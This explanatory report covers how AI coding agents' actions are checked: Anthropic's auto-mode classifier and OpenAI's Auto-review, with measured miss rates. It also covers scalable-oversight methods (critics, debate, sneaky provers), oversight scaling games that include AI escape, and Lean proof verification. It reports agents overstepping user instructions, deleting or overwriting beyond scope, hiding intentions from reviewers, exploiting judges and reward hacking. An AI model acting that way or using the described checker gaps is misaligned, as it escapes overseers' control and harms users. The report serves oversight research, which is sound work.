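1. **Allowed actions.** Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow permission rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules that would let the agent run any code.
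2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can change files in the project folder without a check, because the user can review and reverse those changes with version control.
3. **A fast filter.** Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a language model that answers only yes or no to blocking the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. **Slower reasoning.** If the filter objects, the model considers the same action again and reasons about it before deciding.
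5. **Another route or a person.** If the model still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is there to ask, the program stops.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the checker to approve something, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions, which a separate program looks for. The checker treats anything the agent chose on its own initiative as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not permit the agent to delete a batch of them.

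### What the slower check gains and loses

Anthropic tested the design on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Misses on overreaching actions | Misses on artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
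| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only actions the filter has already flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can never catch anything the filter missed. It reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 ordinary actions. As a result, an agent doing harmless work would reach the limit of 20 blocks, when a person has to step in, after about 5,000 actions instead of roughly 235.

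The reasoning stage also misses more dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then for every 10,000 actions it would remove about 810 false alarms but let through about one more dangerous action. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the extra action could do.

The 17 per cent miss rate is based on nine misses in 52 cases, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the checker to detect.

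In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without intending to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since given the checker more context and added a category of actions that it should never approve. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that Anthropic hired to attack the system, found that the miss rate on its artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened the checker.

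### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in ordinary use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, with 7 meaning damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

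Users chose their own mode, so this is not a randomised test. People who approved actions by hand may have done so because they were working on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. They may also have had less experience or used different models.

Anthropic's comparison covers only flagged sessions, so the result also depends on how many sessions were flagged in each mode, which Anthropic did not report. Suppose both modes led to 24 serious incidents in every 100,000 sessions, but the safety systems flagged 381 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the auto mode ones. The incidents would make up 6.3 per cent of flagged manual sessions and 2.4 per cent of flagged auto mode sessions, as Anthropic found, even though the two modes were equally safe. A better test would randomly assign similar work to the two modes and count the harm across all sessions.

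The comparison still suggests that manual approval does not reliably prevent serious harm, since people were approving actions in the sessions where that harm occurred. This fits the tester experiment, in which the automated check caught far more of the planted commands. Neither result covers a careful expert who reads every command.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions during high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Its original description of auto mode called it an improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who check every action carefully. Some customers also keep human review for some work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, who runs three or four sessions in auto mode at once but personally checks each code review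 that Claude writes for another team. Nuro's engineers also ban the most dangerous commands.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, relies more on the sandbox. Codex works freely inside it, and a separate agent reviews requests to do something outside. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone all 720 times.

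The reviewing agent missed 9.7 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. This figure can't be compared directly with auto mode's 17 per cent, because Anthropic used real cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. A model that hides its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewing agent does not check.

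### Independent tests

Outside researchers found much higher miss rates on tasks with deliberately vague instructions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 such tasks, including cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Auto mode allowed 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. Over a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which skip the checker. Even among the actions it did check, the checker allowed 70 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32 per cent of the permitted ones.

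*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., November 2026) used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker approved 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions, Codex's 93 per cent and Qwen Code's 80 per cent. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of permitted actions than of out-of-scope ones, and using a stronger model as the checker did not make either approve fewer out-of-scope actions.

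These rates are less alarming than they sound, because in 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the user had not mentioned whose files they were. No checker, however capable, could have known about this restriction, although a cautious one could have asked.

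Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to specify which files, jobs or services the agent could change. When the checkers judged the same actions again, their miss rates fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent, and they wrongly blocked no more than 3 per cent of permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25 to 94 per cent for Claude Code and from 34 to 99 per cent for Codex.

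Some errors remained even with clear instructions. Codex's checker approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. Checkers without access to the results of the agent's tool calls also did poorly when a command contained only a job number, which doesn't identify the job's owner. In a separate test of several models with the scope stated, adding those results cut the miss rate for cancelled jobs from 60 to 4 per cent. Anthropic withholds the same information from its checker to protect it from hostile text, but this also makes such errors harder to catch.

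Writing one sentence at the start takes a person far less time than approving every command, and it supplies information that no checker can work out alone. But Yang and colleagues wrote their sentences from the answer key, so the sentences covered every rule that mattered. A manager asking for the billing repair would have to think to mention, before seeing any code, that a customer may pay for two plans.

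## Can other AI systems make checking easier for people?

A manager who does not think of customers with two plans could ask a second AI model what might be wrong with the billing repair. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods like this, which aim to let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided. The second model can criticise the work, or two models can debate it. Software can split the work into parts that a person can check, and developers can train the first model to write reasoning that a weaker checker can follow. These methods leave the decision to a person, unlike the classifiers that approve an agent's actions.

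They all assume that judging a claim about the work is easier than judging the work itself. For instance, confirming a fault in a program usually takes less effort than finding it.

### A second model looks for faults

Suppose the critic receives the complaint, the changed code, the trace and a copy of the customer database. It might write: "Step 4 assumes one plan per customer, but 40 customers have paid for two plans for over a year." The reviewer could then look up one of the 40 and reject the repair in a few minutes. Without the database, the critic could only question the assumption, and the reviewer would have to check it.

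The method goes back to Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022). In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they trained language models on human-written critiques of short summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws, including in summaries written to mislead them, but they saved no appreciable time.

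OpenAI then tried this on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the researchers had a known fault to look for. The contractors then rated other critiques of the same code, and the researchers trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques that would rate highly. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

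Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique were more thorough than those working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT by itself. They mainly helped by deleting some of its false or trivial criticisms. Critic models that reported more nonexistent bugs also tended to catch more real ones, so a developer has to choose between missing real bugs and wasting reviewers' time on false ones.

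Suppose 10 of 100 repairs are faulty, and a critic flags 9 of those and 30 of the sound ones. A reviewer who reads only the flagged repairs investigates 39 instead of 100 and misses one faulty repair. She saves time if investigating a flag takes less than about two and a half times as long as an ordinary review.

CriticGPT also objected to some ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. In 24 per cent of these cases, a person who saw the objection agreed that there was a serious problem. A second contractor who rated "flawless" answers without critiques found a serious problem in 6 per cent of them. Part of this gap arises because the 24 per cent covers only answers that the critic had objected to. The objections still help a reviewer decide what to read again. However, the test programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study faults spread across many files.

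*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI-written reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Respondents also found the AI reviews too long and poor at separating important problems from minor ones. The system misread some equations and tables. The survey measured opinions of the reviews, not how many errors they helped people catch.

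### Two models argue before a judge

In a debate over the billing repair, one model defends it and another attacks it:

1. The attacker argues that step 4 is an unsupported assumption.
2. The defender replies that the older plan is a leftover from the customer's switch.
3. The attacker names a customer who has paid for one plan at each of two offices for three years.
4. The judge looks up that customer and decides.

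The judge has to settle one fact instead of reading the whole trace. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. They showed mathematically that, with perfect debaters, a judge with little computing time could settle problems far too hard to solve directly. But their only experiment used images of handwritten digits, and they wrote that much more research was needed to know whether debate works with human judges.

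The original theory also unrealistically allowed the honest debater's computation to grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest model can win with far less computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. The judge still has to answer the last small question correctly, and a mathematical proof cannot show whether people do.

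Two recent experiments tested whether debates between AI systems help people judge claims. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could ask questions. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Each person judged one debate, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Both experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

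| Share of correct judgements | Debate: before and after | Single adviser: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, but judges were still wrong 30 to 42 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, each session took about 11 minutes and covered a single true-or-false claim, so debate is a slow way to check routine work. In the second, the judges who saw a debate started well below those who saw an adviser and finished nine points ahead, but each group had fewer than 100 people, so that gap could be chance.

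The single adviser often talked judges out of correct answers. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when it argued for a wrong answer against a judge who had started with the right one, the judge changed sides in 71 of 140 sessions. Debate also gave people a better sense of when they were right. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who ended at least 85 per cent confident were correct three times out of four, though only about a quarter of judges were that confident. Majority votes weighted by confidence were right 65 per cent of the time after debate, and letting the judges discuss the case afterwards brought no further improvement.

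An adviser that is wrong half of the time is a weak baseline for testing debate, because real assistants are usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people discuss hard questions with a more realistic adviser, a GPT-4 model that they knew was right most of the time. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online, some with its guidance, and became more confident even in the wrong answers.

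Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both people working alone and the chatbot alone. They found that much of the gain could have come from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy works less well as models become able to answer nearly every question their users can.

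Debaters seem to need an advantage over the judge for debate to help. Carro and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but that without such an advantage it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Their own tests, which replaced the human judge with a weaker AI model, gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

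Developers can also use debates to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this use, in which a critic's argument helps a weak AI judge score a stronger model's answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training made models less likely to earn reward without doing the task as intended. If that result holds up, people would get better work from models even if they never read a debate.

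### Splitting the work into parts a person can check

A person who cannot judge the whole billing repair may be able to get answers to three smaller questions. Does the new code charge for the newest plan only? Can a customer have two plans? Do any customers have two now? A programmer can answer the first, a salesperson can answer the second, and the third takes a database search. Splitting the work this way turns the assumption in step 4 into a separate question, but only if whoever splits it recognises the assumption. Each part can also be correct without the parts working together.

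Google DeepMind tested a version of this for fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). An AI assistant checked 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. It split each sentence into separate factual claims, searched the web, quoted evidence for each claim and rated the sentence. Its ratings were right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual human raters recruited online.

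The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement among the answers as its confidence. This worked better than asking coding agents how sure they were of their repairs. On the 280 sentences with the lowest agreement, the assistant was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for a majority vote of unaided people. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

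The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only one improved accuracy significantly, and it showed the search results and quoted evidence without the assistant's reasoning or verdict. With this help, people's accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and did not fall when it was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were 84 to 86 per cent accurate when the assistant was right, but did worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing opposing arguments, as in a one-round debate, made no clear difference in either case.

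When the raters had evidence and decided by majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3 per cent. Raters got through about 15 sentences an hour, and each of the 280 sentences needed about six ratings, so the work took roughly 110 hours. About 70 more sentences received the right label than with the AI alone, which works out to over an hour and a half of human time per additional correct label.

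In a later round, more practised raters got 82.7 per cent right unaided. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the assistant's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A company that introduces such an assistant would have to keep testing whether it still helps.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Jain and colleagues' combined result is unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

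The effect of combining people with AI depended on which performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When the same set-up was used to identify birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

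In nearly all of these experiments, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but could easily be due to chance.

The same researchers have since built a version that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers about generative AI, most of them newer. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of the better partner in the experiments that also tested the AI alone. Results were better in experiments where people and AI divided the work. This finding is exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways, and the human checks on the agents' data were small.

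These averages are limited evidence for removing people wherever the AI is better, because researchers can calculate them only for tasks with known answers and the calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she catches the rare mistake that would do the most damage. The averages are better evidence against giving her a finished answer and asking whether she agrees.

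### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Developers can also change how the first model writes. For Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, researchers at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Legibility here means how easily a checker can tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Each round of training works as follows:

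1. Train the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it gives the correct ones higher scores.
2. Train the prover in two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. Add the new solutions to the mixture and train a fresh verifier, which now has to cope with the latest tricks.

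If the billing agent were trained this way, its sneaky role would write reports meant to get the verifier to accept a false assumption. Later verifiers would learn to mark down unsupported claims, and the helpful role would learn either to give evidence that a customer can have only one plan or to avoid assuming it.

The researchers first trained a model for correct answers alone. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Over successive rounds of prover-verifier training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. This is one of the few experiments in which an AI method both raised accuracy and saved time. The sneaky solutions became harder to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

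Making the prover clearer also made it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports an accuracy of about 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. A company would have to decide whether 20 more right answers in every 100 are worth having if people can no longer tell which answers are wrong.

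Kim and Lee try to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the job between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to make it easier to check, without changing the answer. In their test, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9 per cent, while a model trained by the older method was right 22.3 per cent of the time. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The older method may also have done badly because their version gave the model no room to reason before writing its proof.

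A translated solution may have little to do with how the solver reached its answer, which matters mainly when an overseer wants to know why an agent acted. Both methods also need training problems with known answers, which most office work doesn't provide. If the verifier has no information about customers with two offices, training doesn't reward the prover for mentioning them.

Training also depends on the verifier's size. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, it worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the bottom of that range, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

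### When the gap grows

A method that works with a slightly weaker overseer may fail with a much weaker one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They call the overseer the Guard and the overseen model the Houdini. If the Guard is rated G and the Houdini H in a game, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). Equally rated players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven.

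Each AI model played both roles against the others and received a separate rating for each role. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once further ability no longer helps.

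The researchers also calculated the benefit of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. The table gives estimates for the best number of steps when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
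| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate adds almost nothing despite looking best, because a judge who guesses would be right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

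In the games Debate and Wargames, stronger models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis, which favours oversight. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from greater ability than Guards did, because stronger Houdinis wrote more backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

These percentages are poor predictions for real systems. The Guards were AI models rather than people, the Houdinis were only following instructions to misbehave, and the nested results come from a formula that treats each step as independent. If an early mistake made later overseers unreliable, the true success rate could be much lower. The comparison between games is more useful because it suggests choosing tasks in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the model it oversees.

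### Can the helper make the same mistake?

A critic that also assumes customers have only one plan will approve step 4, and AI judges do share many errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 mistakes that a specialised judging model had made with high confidence. A panel of three leading language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. Errors in the answer key may explain some of this agreement, but probably not all of it.

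Adding judges therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If each pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, then K judges are equivalent to about K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of about 0.7 in panels drawn from one model family and 0.95 in panels drawn from another. Five judges are then equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges in the first family and barely more than one in the second. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

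One response is to use different models. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate. When all seven were the same model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (16.5 against 8.6 per cent). In panels of mixed models, they gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones (27.8 against 11.1 per cent), and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that mixed panels still share more mistakes than independent judges would. For the billing repair, one critic with access to the customer database would probably be more useful than five without it, even if the five came from different companies.

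Using different models also cannot help with problems that are too hard for all of them. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) tested AI judges on solutions that used a shortcut to reach the right answer to a science problem, and found that the judges missed shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability. People most need help with these problems, but this is where a judge's failure to flag a shortcut is the weakest evidence that the method was sound.

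Another reply is to reward the helper for finding faults, so that it gains nothing by agreeing. CriticGPT was trained this way, and debate gives one side an incentive to attack. But rewarding a critic for every accepted complaint also rewards it for inventing convincing ones. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training through debate improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The reward has to depend on whether the fault is real, so a person or another system must be able to establish that.

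A company can test an AI critic the way it tests human reviewers, by planting faults in a sample of work and counting how many the critic catches. If the critic catches 45 of 50, its true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 79 and 96 per cent. The result may not carry over to faults that occur naturally. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs they inserted were more severe and harder for people to spot than bugs that ChatGPT had produced and reviewers had already caught.

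The people who use the helper can learn from the same tests. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 results. When people received explanations from the AI and later learned whether its answers were right, the person and AI together tended to do better than either alone. With explanations but no such feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. The reanalysis compares different studies, so other differences between them may explain the pattern, but telling reviewers the results of spot checks would take little effort.

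Those checks should include answers that are almost right. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used AI to help decide which legal provision a piece of illegal online content had broken. Their accuracy fell most when the AI's suggestion was almost right, and least when it was far off the subject.

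## When can proof checkers and tests replace reading?

An AI critic can share the mistakes of the model it criticises, and either of them can persuade a reader of something false. A proof assistant avoids both problems because it tests reasoning against fixed rules. Lean, the one most mathematicians use, is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and their proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This involves so many steps that in practice it takes a computer.

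### How Lean checks a proof

Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces Lean with a theorem about as small as a theorem can be. With its proof filled in, it looks like this:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The statement is the part between the colon and the ":=", and the proof comes after "by". Here the proof is "rfl", short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. An author who has not finished can write "sorry" instead, which closes any goal without proving it. Anyone checking a proof must therefore make sure no "sorry" remains.

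In a longer proof, Lean expands each command into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then tests every step against the rules of logic, a few axioms and the theorems it has already accepted. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. Every step gets the same check, so a longer proof takes more computer time but no extra human reading. Premise 3 of the bottleneck argument, that longer reasoning takes more effort to check, is therefore false for this kind of work.

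The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spate of bugs found in 2026, in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked. The usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers written by different programmers, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement.

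### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel establishes that a proof fits its statement, but a person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses to see whether it means what it should. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, illustrates this with a faulty attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. His code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. It omits the theorem's condition that the numbers be positive. Lean's natural numbers (written ℕ) include 0, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would discover this mistake sooner or later, since nobody could prove the statement.

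The same slip is more dangerous in the other direction. Suppose somebody asks an AI system for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and it returns this:

```
theorem fermat_was_wrong :
    ∃ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 ∧ a^n + b^n = c^n :=
  ⟨0, 0, 0, 3, by norm_num⟩
```

Lean accepts it. The theorem is true and the proof is valid, but only because the statement allows a or b to be zero. If it required both to be positive, the proof would fail. A reader who knows that ℕ includes 0 needs perhaps half a minute to see the problem. Someone told only that Lean has checked a counterexample to Fermat would never see it.

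Some statements take far longer to read. Buzzard mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. It relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts vet. He also describes a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

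He considers the proof itself the best evidence that this statement is right. That is reasonable for some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would be missing from the list, and the classification would be false and unprovable. But if a definition were too broad, the statement would be easier to prove, so the proof would not reveal the error.

### The Riemann hypothesis

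On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and Mathlib states it in one line. In words, wherever the zeta function equals zero, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is ½. (The line also excludes the input 1, where the function has no natural value.)

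People had written Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement and not a lookalike, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it.

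Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes to check it, and the checker con-leche took just over three minutes on a large computer. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that only code was released because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Just reading them at three minutes a page would take 12,500 hours, or about six working years.

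For comparison, a human-written proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the same day, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that another mathematician had been reading for months. According to Torres, within about eight hours of its release several readers had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

The certificate shows that the hypothesis is true, but anyone who wants to use the proof's ideas still has to find them in the code. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes Sutherland as expecting much work to go into understanding the details.

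### Number theory and cryptography

Google DeepMind's agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in December 2026. In some number systems, factorisation into primes is not unique. For example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). A class group measures how badly uniqueness fails. The agents proved that, for systems built from the square root of a negative number, the part of the class group associated with the prime 5 has an average size of exactly 2, as Cohen and Lenstra predicted in 1984 (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*).

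The agents also wrote Lean proofs of the main theorems in both of DeepMind's papers and added no axioms, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). But Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) noted that the company had not yet released the code. Outside mathematicians could therefore read the 261 pages of argument but not the formal statements, which matter most to a human checker. The statements need care because an average over infinitely many number systems has no meaning until someone fixes the order in which to count them.

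Cryptography needs another kind of judgement. In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about grids of points and is meant to resist quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reports that Lean checked the proofs. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than people had thought possible.

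Proving the theorem did not show whether anyone's data was at risk. A theorem about how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the problem does not give the time for a key of a particular length, and the lattices in the theorem may differ from those in use. A panel of cryptographers assessed the risk in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that the algorithm does not break the two American standards based on lattices, but they expected the attack to improve, which a proof checker could not have predicted.

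### What happened when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts

Human reviewers had a much harder time with the 722 manuscripts on 372 problems that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Three days after the release, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* predicted that taking stock of the manuscripts would take months, if not years.

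Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Experts had to read the rest, and some of the experts could not. Mihalis Dafermos, who works on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that several papers in his field were too vague for him to point to a specific flaw. An algebraic topologist complained that mathematicians "simply don't have the resources to correct the record". The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of over 800 mathematicians, called for a boycott of OpenAI.

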